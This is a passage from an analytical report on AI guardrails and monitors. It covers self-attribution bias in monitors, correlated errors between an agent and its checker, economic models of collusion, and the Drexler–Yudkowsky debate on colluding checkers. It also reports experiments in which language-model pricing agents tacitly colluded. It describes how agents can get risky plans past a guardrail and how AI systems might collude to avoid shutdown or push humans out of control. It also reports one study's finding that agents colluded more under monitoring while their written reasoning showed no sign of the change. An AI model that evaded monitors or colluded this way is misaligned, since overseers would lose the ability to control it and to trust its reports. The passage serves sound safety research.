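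*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the action the same and changing only how it was presented. Ten models rated actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. The action appeared either in a new conversation as material from a user or as something the model itself had just done. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one coding test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code.

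The bias was greatest for bad work. In a new conversation, the models rated a correct piece of code above an incorrect one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated code in the same response where they wrote it. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason had much effect. The bias was weaker when another model had actually written the code, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could overestimate how well it will work.

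Khullar and colleagues compare the result to collusion between scheming monitors, although they think the cause is probably different. Some other experiments have investigated models that shield other models on purpose, but this result doesn't require that. Checking the action in a new conversation is an easy remedy for this particular bias. The Predictor should largely avoid the bias, because it answers each question separately and would receive the agent's earlier actions only as records of what happened.

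### Guardrails made from existing models

LawZero's first guardrail will probably be an adapted language model. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that it won't build its own language model from scratch in the short term. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues justify starting this way as "anytime preparedness", since nobody knows when agents will become dangerous and a weaker safeguard might be all that is ready by then.

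A guardrail adapted from an existing model isn't non-agentic in the intended sense, because that model has usually been trained to please users, which LawZero blames for flattery and unintended goals. The agents the guardrail checks were trained the same way, so it could easily share their weaknesses. If both have learned to give confident, well-written explanations the benefit of the doubt, a false explanation written that way will get past both.

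Further training might make the guardrail's mistakes less similar to the agent's. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it to produce short explanations of what could be going on, so it might consider that someone is impersonating the supplier even if the agent never did. But the guardrail would still rely on its original training to judge how likely that is. If it was originally trained on the same documents as the agent, it could produce the right explanation and wrongly judge it unlikely.

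Before relying on the guardrail, the company could check this by giving both systems the same past frauds, recording which ones each accepts, and calculating $\rho$.

### Would training from scratch make the mistakes different?

A Scientist AI trained from scratch would learn from much the same books, articles and websites as the agents it checks. But its training data would label claims as claims rather than established facts, and it wouldn't have learned to please anyone, so it should share fewer of the agents' errors that come from imitation or flattery.

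A non-agentic guardrail would still have to work out why many people make the same claim. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that the truth or falsehood of a claim will often be the simplest explanation for what many different sources say about it, and they acknowledge that this needs testing. The assumption could fail if the sources aren't independent.

For example, suppose five trade magazines say that a service for verifying bank accounts is reliable. The Predictor initially assigns this a 10% probability, and each magazine is twice as likely to call the service reliable if it is than if it isn't. Five independent reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78%. If four of the magazines copied the fifth, there is only one independent report, and the odds are 2:9, or 18%. A good Predictor would account for possible copying, but if the data contain no sign of it, the Predictor could end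 up assigning the service as high a probability of being reliable as an ordinary language model does.

Training from scratch also can't supply facts that are missing from everyone's data. Bengio and colleagues recognise that even a well-trained Predictor can be overconfident, just as a well-established scientific theory can fail when tested under new conditions. Their safety theorem doesn't cover errors in the posterior. Better agents might make the overlap worse. If the agent and the guardrail both become very good at drawing conclusions from the same data, more of their remaining mistakes will come from the data. This could partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes, though neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested that explanation.

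Two systems that lack the same information can still make different decisions. Suppose the agent and the guardrail both estimate a 40% chance that the letter is forged. The agent might go ahead because the letter is more likely to be genuine than not, but a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the payment. This is an advantage of the design, since a strict threshold reduces $q$ even when both systems make the same estimates. It only helps if the guardrail's estimate reflects its uncertainty. If both systems put the chance of forgery at 1%, the payment goes through.

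### Why errors collect among approved actions

A guardrail can be right on average and still underestimate the risk of everything it approves. Suppose an agent drafts 20 plans that each have a 10% chance of causing harm. The guardrail's estimates are spread evenly between 4% and 16%, so they average 10%, and it approves any plan with an estimate below 5%. About one plan in twelve passes. If the errors are independent, there is about an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 plans passes. Any plan that does pass is at least twice as risky as the guardrail estimated.

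An agent can get a risky plan past the guardrail without understanding the guardrail or wanting to deceive it, if it keeps proposing plans until one is approved. The approval process then selects plans whose risk the guardrail has underestimated, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with a lot of computing power for planning can turn a small ambiguity in a safety rule into a serious problem.

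Similarity between the two systems adds to this. A well-meaning agent discards plans it considers dangerous, so most harmful plans that reach the guardrail are ones whose danger the agent missed. A guardrail with the same blind spots will miss much of that danger too.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights on pairs of opposing claims, with exactly one true claim in each pair. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The figure for a real guardrail could be much lower, because half of the claims in these tests were false. If two systems jointly accept 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, the false share of what they accept is 10% when half of all claims are false, and about 0.01% when one claim in 1,000 is false. But an agent that keeps revising rejected plans will submit a far higher proportion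 of bad proposals than one in 1,000, which brings the guardrail's conditions closer to those in the tests.

### What reduces shared error

Using models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. Among families with more than one model, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.30. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. The formula's correlation term fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points, while the $pq$ term rose from 4.9 to 5.1. With another kind of probe, pairing different families brought no improvement.

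Accuracy made a bigger difference. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' written answers, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the $pq$ part, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. The comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on labelled examples. Still, it suggests that a company choosing between a very accurate guardrail and a slightly more unusual one should often choose the accurate one. LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design, which is plausible for this kind of failure.

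If a company wants a guardrail that makes different mistakes from the agent, it should measure the difference instead of relying on the brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that similarity in how models generate text can predict which of them will fail together. There is also some evidence that differences in knowledge are useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Variation in the accuracy gap between the two models explained part of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the gap.

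Giving the guardrail different evidence from the agent seems more promising than using a different model. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that wrong approvals spread among monitors that read the same record but not to monitors that read a different one, and that adding a check based on fixed rules also helped. The company could, for example, compare the account number with its own past payments or phone the supplier on a number it already has, since a convincing letter would not affect either check.

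People can also provide a different method of checking. On Kohli's measure of independent votes, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. More sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when they used the correct answers.

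Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a model agrees that one number is below another and also that it is above it, one of those answers must be wrong. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. On three datasets, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. But it can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. The Predictor's training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so its remaining errors are likely to be consistent ones, and the test would reveal little about them.

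The remaining option is to check the guardrail's judgments against measured outcomes. Khullar and colleagues ran the code that models had written against its tests, which showed that the models were overrating their own bad code. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model separately, since a judge can be accurate about one model and too generous to another. The company could do the same by recording which approved payments turned out to be fraudulent and investigating a random sample of approved payments for unnoticed fraud. This works for $40,000 invoices because the company can survive a few losses while it learns. A catastrophic action that nobody has ever taken has no outcomes to measure, and the agent and the guardrail are both likely to know very little about it.

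## Can checks between AI systems be arranged so that collusion fails?

Economists have studied when it pays to employ a supervisor who might take bribes. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), Jean Tirole describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor reports on it, and a principal, such as the owner, relies on the report. His examples of supervisors include an auditor who inspects a company for its buyer and a head waiter who watches the waiters for a restaurant's owner. An AI agent, its guardrail and the company that uses them fill the same three roles.

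Tirole illustrates the problem with a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can see only that the parts have arrived. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are faulty, but he can lie. If the owner can observe every payment between the supervisor and the worker, she can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and basing the worker's pay on the report.

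Secret payments between the worker and the supervisor undermine this. A worker whose pay depends on the report will share the extra money with the supervisor in return for a good report. The owner could pay the supervisor for finding faults, but the worker and supervisor can agree in advance to share whatever she pays either of them. In Tirole's example, they then do best by hiding the faults, however much the owner offers. The reports become worthless, and she would do better without a supervisor.

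Tirole expects colluding parties to secretly exchange favours more often than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, so managers had trouble learning what went on in the workshops. Two AI systems with goals might similarly trade computing power, favourable reports or help avoiding shutdown.

### The price of an honest report

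The owner's position improves if bribes lose value on the way, an assumption that *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes to a later model of Tirole's, from 1992. Suppose the supervisor has found evidence that would cost the agent 10. The agent will pay up to 10 to suppress it, but a fifth of any bribe disappears, perhaps because the two have to disguise it. At most 8 reaches the supervisor, so the principal can prevent the deal by paying at least 8 for the report. If the agent gains $G$ from a suppressed report and a share $\lambda$ of the bribe is lost, the condition is

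$$\text{reward for reporting} \ \geq\ (1-\lambda)\,G$$

If bribes keep their full value, the reward for honesty has to be 10, but if they lose half their value, 5 is enough. Making bribes harder to pass therefore reduces the reward needed.

The reward also grows with the stakes. If suppressing a report on a forged invoice is worth $40,000 to the agent, the principal has to offer the supervisor $32,000. If the agent stands to gain its freedom from human control, the principal may have nothing to offer that matches it. A supervisor who earns 8 for every reported fault also has a reason to invent faults, so the principal needs a way to catch false accusations.

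It's also unclear what would count as a reward for an AI supervisor. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that changing an AI agent's incentives requires either understanding what motivates it or assuming that it responds to incentives as people do. That assumption can fail. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling AI agents that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. When researchers hinted that an agent should collude and then told it that they would monitor its thoughts, it colluded significantly more, and its written reasoning gave no noticeable sign of the change.

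Punishment has similar difficulties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer whose model has been banned for colluding could change it by 1% and release it under a new name.

### A supervisor without goals

If the Predictor has no stake in what happens, as its training is meant to ensure, the agent cannot bribe it. This is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 1 in the formula, so an honest report requires no reward. The Predictor is like Tirole's supervisor on a fixed wage, except that the principal doesn't have to watch for secret payments to it.

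In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and train an auditor by rewarding it. They draw on a 1974 article by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed paying law enforcers enough to make collusion unprofitable. In their model, a solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to inspect.

Suppose the solver gains 2 from a bad answer and loses 10 if caught. The solver then breaks even on bad answers when the auditor inspects 20% of answers. Suppose also that the auditor gains 8 for catching a bad answer, loses 2 for flagging a good one, and loses 1 on every inspection. The auditor then breaks even on inspections when 70% of answers are good, because 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0. The model's only equilibrium is where both break even.

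If the penalty doubles to 20, inspecting 10% of answers is enough to deter the solver, so the auditor inspects half as often. The share of good answers stays at 70%, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. The harsher penalty therefore raises the share of answers that are bad and uninspected from 24% to 27%.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that training may not settle at this equilibrium, and they suggest changing the rewards as the two systems learn. They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote programs, the other wrote tests to expose bugs, and a controller chose among eight sets of rewards. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% when the rewards were fixed. This was a single training run, and on a separate set of problems the solver avoided some errors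 by declining to answer much more often. The experiment shows that adjusting the rewards can improve a pair's work, but it didn't test whether the two would collude.

A Predictor needs no reward to keep checking, so it avoids the trade-off between penalties and inspections. But its estimate of the risk an agent poses should still fall as the agent builds up a good record, because that record is evidence of honesty. An agent planning one large theft could behave well for a year first to lower the estimate. After a year without an incident, the people who pay for the computing may also be tempted to save money by checking only one payment in ten.

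### Who still gains from a lax check

A guardrail without goals still has an operator, who decides how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety limit as something people set from outside, and their theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor. An agent, or a person who profits from it, could therefore try to influence the operator instead of tampering with the Predictor.

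The operator may not need any persuading. Suppose a service company sells the agent that pays the invoices and also runs the guardrail. Blocking a genuine payment costs $200 in delays and complaints, and paying a forged invoice loses $40,000. If $p$ is the probability of forgery, blocking is worthwhile when

$$p \times 40{,}000 \ >\ (1-p) \times 200$$

The right threshold is therefore about 0.5%. But if the service company bears all the costs of blocking and only 1% of the fraud losses, or $400, its own best threshold is 33%. An invoice with a 29% chance of being forged, like the one with the unfamiliar account number, would then go through even though the Predictor had estimated the risk correctly. If the service company had to repay half of its customers' losses, its best threshold would drop to about 1%.

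*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, rather than to falsify a report afterwards. A lax threshold has much the same effect and is harder to prove, since every report is accurate and the operator can say that customers wanted fewer delays.

A company that sells only the agent also benefits when guardrails block less, because its product then completes more tasks. If it can choose the guardrail's supplier, suppliers have a reason to compete by interrupting less often. The company might also train new versions of its agent on the proposals that guardrails rejected. This can be dangerous even if nobody at the company wants fraud, because the training rewards whatever gets approved, including harmful proposals in a more acceptable form.

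Organisations already have ways of limiting ordinary conflicts of interest like these. Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and agents keep their side deals, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also expects organisations to give middle levels fixed rules instead of discretion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adds independent observers, who sit in on procurement meetings only to watch for side deals. For a guardrail, these measures could mean writing the threshold into the contract, having an outside auditor approve every change to the threshold, and replacing the auditor every few years.

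### Drexler's case for many checkers

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes using AI systems that answer questions far better than people can to help solve AI safety problems. His proposal doesn't require any single AI to be trustworthy. The usual objection is that such systems might give deceptive answers, and that having some check the others wouldn't help because they would all collude. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it.

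He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. There he defines oracles as non-agentic but treats each one as an actor that might have a reason to deceive, so the argument is supposed to work even if training has accidentally produced goals.

Drexler lists conditions that help collusion, opposite conditions that disrupt it, and design choices that would bring the second set about:

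| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| Defectors | The scheme works even if some systems refuse to join | The scheme fails unless every system joins | Use several critics, any of which can expose a deception |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics conflicting tasks |
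| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows through a few narrow channels | Connect systems only where the work requires it |
| Repetition | The systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and few actions are visible | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge | All the systems know their situation | They lack important facts about it | Give each system only the information its task needs |

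Drexler's 2019 list had five of these conditions, and he added communication later. He argues that engineers would want most of these design choices anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

The history of cartels gives some support to the list. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* reports that firms collude more easily when there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they can see what the others do. Regulators therefore often recommend sealed bids over open auctions, because sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing in time to retaliate. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises because the announcements had allowed them to signal to each other. In France, three mobile operators tacitly avoided offering cheap plans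 until a fourth entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands.

These cases show that changing the conditions can break up collusion between firms. They're weaker evidence about AI systems that might predict one another's choices much better than managers can.

### Ten checkers and one objection

Adding checkers helps only if they can disagree. Suppose ten checkers examine a deceptive plan and each has an independent 30% chance of flagging it. The probability that none flags it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If the ten are copies that always behave alike, that probability is 70%, the same as for a single checker. If they behave alike on half of all plans and independently on the rest, it is still about 36%. Checkers that make the same errors can also fail together without colluding.

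These figures assume that one objection is enough to stop the plan. If two are needed, the ten independent checkers let the plan through 15% of the time. If a majority is needed, meaning six objections, they let it through 95% of the time. Requiring a majority makes collusion much easier because the plan succeeds even if five checkers object.

But if one objection is enough to stop a plan, a single false alarm can block a harmless one. If each checker wrongly objects to 2% of harmless plans, ten independent checkers together block about 18% of them. Agarwal and colleagues add that when there are several critics, each may leave the work to the others, or one false alarm may set off more. They suggest rewarding only objections that help reach a correct verdict, though they admit it may be hard to tell which ones do.

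Drexler writes that designers should often count several copies of a model as one source of information. He thinks some precautions can still work among copies. If they can't communicate, they can't make plans that depend on new information, and without a shared clock they can't synchronize their actions. An auditor can restart a copy from a saved state many times and vary what it sees, which makes some kinds of deception risky for the copy. These precautions don't stop copies from giving the same deceptive answer to the same question.

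### When silence is a bad bet

Drexler's argument is partly about what a deceptive checker would expect the others to do. Here is a simplified version with invented payoffs. A checker gets $V$ if all $n$ checkers stay silent and the plan succeeds. It gets $r$ if it reports the plan, and nothing if it stays silent while another checker reports. If it thinks that each of the others will independently stay silent with probability $q$, silence pays only when

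$$q^{\,n-1}\,V \ >\ r$$

With two checkers and $q = 0.9$, the plan has to be worth only 1.1 times the reward for reporting it. With ten checkers, this rises to 2.6 times the reward, or about 25 times if $q$ is 0.7.

Leniency programmes for cartels work on the same principle. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by being the first to tell the European Commission about a price-fixing cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes a similar rule for AI, in which the first agent to hand over evidence of collusion escapes punishment, and agents that report later get less leniency. This raises $r$. It also lowers $q$, because every member of the group knows the others have a reason to report first.

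### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to Drexler's argument in an online discussion in 2022. He thinks it is hubris to believe that you could keep twenty systems far smarter than you from cooperating if they would all get a better outcome that way than by betraying each other. In his view, each system could model the range of others it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Humans couldn't join the deal because we can't model such systems well enough.

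In the formula, this means $q$ approaches 1. Adding more checkers then barely helps, because if each checker is 99.9% sure of each of the others, $0.999^9$ is about 0.991, and the plan needs to be worth only 1% more than the reward for reporting it.

Giving AI systems opposed objectives may not do much to prevent collusion either. Suppose two systems each want sole control of the same data centre, and neither can get it while people are in charge. They can agree to push the people out and then toss a coin for it, which gives each an even chance instead of none. Such a deal is pointless only if their goals are exact opposites, so that whatever helps one harms the other equally. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods give anyone enough control to produce such a pair.

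Yudkowsky also thinks it is dangerous to build AIs that try to catch each other lying, because they have to think about other minds and deception. He would rather build one system that works on a narrow engineering problem and never thinks about minds. A guardrail can't be that kind of system, since it has to predict what a deceptive agent might do.

He conceded that there was no formal proof of his position and that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. But he asked how anyone could use those weaker systems to prevent a disaster once somebody built stronger ones. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help design and test defences, which would make the stronger ones much less able to do harm.

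### Do capable systems need aims of their own?

Drexler's main answer is that a system can solve problems at a superintelligent level without being a mind with aims. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he writes that "intelligence isn't a thing". He means that intelligence is a property of a system, like skill at translation, and that talk of "the AIs" wrongly suggests a group of beings with common interests. If a checker has no aims, $V$ is zero and it never gains by staying silent, however well it can predict the other systems.

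Drexler says his argument does not assume that the systems have limited intelligence. In 2019 he also considered a worst case, in which every superintelligent system deduces that others like it exist and is inclined to cooperate with them. He argued that such systems would also deduce that some other systems were unlike them and had the job of exposing them, and would conclude that deception was too risky. That conclusion depends on the critics being different from the systems they check. If they are near-copies, the same reasoning favours collusion.

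Drexler puts the burden of proof on people who reject his approach. He quotes Paul Christiano's remark that "for now we don't have" an explicit argument that collusion is robust, with assumptions people could assess. This is a fair complaint about the claim that collusion is inevitable. But anyone relying on an ensemble of checkers has to show that their own ensemble is safe, not just that a safe one could exist. A commenter on Drexler's later post *the open agency model* agreed that collusion isn't guaranteed, but added that it isn't ruled out either.

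Drexler's two lines of argument are also in tension. Setting critics against proposers works best if the critics have a strong objective of finding faults, but systems trained to pursue objectives are the most likely to end up with goals they could advance by bargaining with each other. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against an ensemble of such systems and much weaker against systems that only predict. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether developers can build very capable systems without giving them goals, which is also what Bengio and colleagues are trying to do.

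### Pairs and ensembles

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. His proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, divides an AI system into parts that model the world, plan and act. In answers to likely questions, posted under the proposal, he says Drexler has convinced him that collusion can be made very unlikely, but he thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For two systems that interact without such constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion probably becomes almost certain as they become more superintelligent.

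His example of a two-player case is debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If both would gain from misleading the judge, each has to count on only one other system to cooperate, and there is no third system to object.

davidad doesn't give a proof for either half of this view. The formula supports him on moderately uncertain systems, since ten checkers make silence a much worse bet than two. But it gives less support to his confidence in large ensembles of superintelligent systems. If two such systems can predict each other almost perfectly, ten may be able to do so as well, unless the designers have kept them different and short of information. Careful design therefore seems more important than size.

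His architecture also includes a precaution that doesn't depend on the number of systems. In some parts of it, AIs suggest where a program should search for a proof, and an algorithm checks each step of the proof. Even if all the AIs colluded, their suggestions could slow the search but couldn't make a false result pass. This works for statements that a program can prove, such as that a piece of software meets a formal specification, but not for claims such as that a supplier's letter is genuine.

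### One guardrail and one agent

A single guardrail that checks a single agent meets few of Drexler's conditions. With only two systems, it clearly fails the condition on numbers. Collusion would need both systems, since the guardrail can stop it alone, but this means that preventing collusion depends entirely on the guardrail refusing to take part.

How similar the guardrail is to the agent depends on how the developers built it. If they adapted it from the same language model as the agent, the two share a history and perhaps goals, which is about the worst case on Drexler's list. A Scientist AI trained from scratch would have a different training objective and, if the training worked, no goals to share, though it would still learn from much of the same text.

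The conditions on communication and repetition are only partly met. The guardrail returns only a probability or a decision to block, so it can't easily send the agent a plan. But the agent has to describe its proposals in detail, and closing that channel would make the guardrail useless. As for repetition, the Predictor is stateless, so it can't return an earlier favour, but the agent may remember every decision and learn from it. Any record of past payments that the Scaffold supplies weakens this protection further.

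The designers also can't keep the guardrail ignorant of its situation. To judge what an agent might do, the guardrail has to know a lot about agents, guardrails and how an agent might deceive a guardrail. Drexler's advice to give each system only what its task requires doesn't help much here, because this task requires nearly all the information the designers might want to withhold.

If training accidentally gave the guardrail goals, the guardrail and the agent would be close to the two-player case in which both Yudkowsky and davidad expect collusion. The guardrail's narrow output and lack of memory would make collusion harder, but probably wouldn't prevent it between very capable systems. A single non-agentic guardrail therefore protects against collusion mainly by having no stake in the outcome, and the way the check is arranged adds little.

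The two approaches work well together. If a single objection can stop a plan, an ensemble needs only one checker that has no stake in the plan and can recognise the harm, even if all the others are colluding. A company could therefore add a Scientist AI to a group of ordinary AI critics, along with a simple program that compares account numbers and a person who phones the supplier. This mix would also give some protection if the Scientist AI turned out to have goals. Using several Scientist AIs would add less, because the same training method could fail in the same way each time, and the theorem of Bengio and colleagues covers only one Predictor.

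The company would also have to divide control over the checks. If one manager can change the thresholds of all the guardrails, someone who wants a payment approved only has to persuade that manager.

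## What do experiments and incidents show about AI systems coordinating?

The argument about many checkers used mostly invented payoffs. Since 2020, researchers have also put AI systems in situations where coordinating would benefit them and recorded what the systems did. The most thorough experiments are about prices, because economists can calculate what sellers would charge if they competed and if a single owner controlled them all.

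### Pricing programs that stopped competing

Several of these experiments use a market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.47, each firm earns about 22. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if one firm charges 1.92 and the other drops its price to 1.65, the first earns about 20 and the second about 41.

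So undercutting pays unless the rival responds. If the response brings both prices down to 1.47, the firm that cut its price first gains about 7 once, then loses about 11 every round until prices recover. Two sellers who understand this can keep prices high without discussing it.

*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) studies two simple learning programs that set prices in this market. Each program used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each choice will earn now and later. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages, but they came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut its price too, then gradually raised it again over several rounds.

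These programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them. The result is also fragile. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such prices depends on timing and what each program can observe. Later researchers found that it also depends on how much the programs experiment and whether they are alike.

### The same result with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used language models to set prices, which removed the training period. Two agents based on GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes to itself for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or retaliating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

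The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases the number of units sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the maximum. A shopkeeper choosing between the two sets of instructions would have no reason to expect this.

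High prices alone don't show that the agents were avoiding a price war. To test whether they were, Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that warned against price wars, and let the market continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Because the researchers changed only the notes, this is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the price. The agents' prices also fitted a pattern of reward and punishment, much like that of the Q-learning programs.

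When the researchers told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, average prices barely moved, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. In theory, these agents should have competed harder, because a later price war would matter less to them. The table shows average results for the last 50 rounds.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
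| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.689 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.685 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to avoid undermining profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Single-owner benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from 21 markets that the researchers ran in February 2026. The average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the single-owner price, but the average profit was only 43% of the way. If both agents had always charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, which is more than they did, so prices must have varied a good deal between the two firms or from run to run. The collusion was imperfect, but customers still paid more than they would have at the competitive price.

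Stronger models have come out since then. In a 2025 follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, so it isn't specific to one company.

### How far it depends on the setup

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most of these studies put identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Fish and colleagues had partly tested this by giving the two GPT-4 agents different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. That gives each firm a reason to switch to the more aggressive instructions, but if both do, they earn less than if neither did.

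Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed challenge in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They used a more competitive market, in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller and prices should fall almost to cost. They first ran seven standard learning programs against each other in every pairing. Leaving out one program that behaved unusually, called UCB, 20 of the remaining 21 pairings ended up near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

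When UCB played against a copy of itself, prices stayed close to the maximum, even though neither copy used the other's price to decide its own. This may be because the copies chose the same prices at the same time. If two identical programs always choose the same price, each will learn that the highest price earns the most, without either having to threaten or reward the other. Such behavior looks like collusion from the outside but is closer to correlated error.

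The language models' pricing depended on what they could see. Bichler and colleagues built one kind of agent that read the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in the harsher market. Another kind read only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds it issued a set of probabilities, and a program used them to draw its prices. Two of these agents ended up close to the competitive price.

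The researchers then went back to the first market and changed one feature at a time. Whether the agent chose a price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference. The sizes of these effects are rough, because each variation had five runs and results varied widely between runs. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed the rival's reactions when agents saw the full history and the rival's prices, compared with at most 6% when they saw only a summary and no rival prices.

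Prices fell when the agents couldn't see what their rival charged, which supports Drexler's view that collusion is harder when systems see little of each other's actions. The change is also a reason not to describe a model as collusive or competitive in itself, since the outcome depended on the information the model received.

The outcome also depended on the opponent. One simple program raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. In a single run, a language model matched that program's price from round 3 onwards, and both reached the maximum by round 21. But a program that learned faster, and could work out what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell.

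Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", partly because of its legal meaning. In the sense that matters for guardrails, the GPT-4 result is a fairly clear case of collusion, because the agents kept prices high to avoid retaliation and customers paid more as a result. The UCB result is not a clear case. Neither experiment shows how often collusion happens in real markets. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that firms adopting AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, but those firms might just have become better at judging what customers would pay.

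### Auctions, divided markets and messages

The same tendency appears when agents bid. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete in repeated auctions for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push the bids up to nearly the item's full value. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid far less and made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids are more likely to win. Each set of instructions had only 12 runs, but the difference is large.

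Firms can also avoid competing by specialising. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several goods and chose how much of each to produce. Although the firms couldn't talk to each other, they remembered earlier rounds and divided the goods between them. The paper also cites Affonso (2026), who studied online platforms and sellers that learned separately to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers without any agreement. The platforms and sellers had different jobs, as an agent and its guardrail do.

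Agents may coordinate more when they can communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used other means of communication to collude. *Secret Collusion among Generative AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) studies whether language models can communicate secretly.

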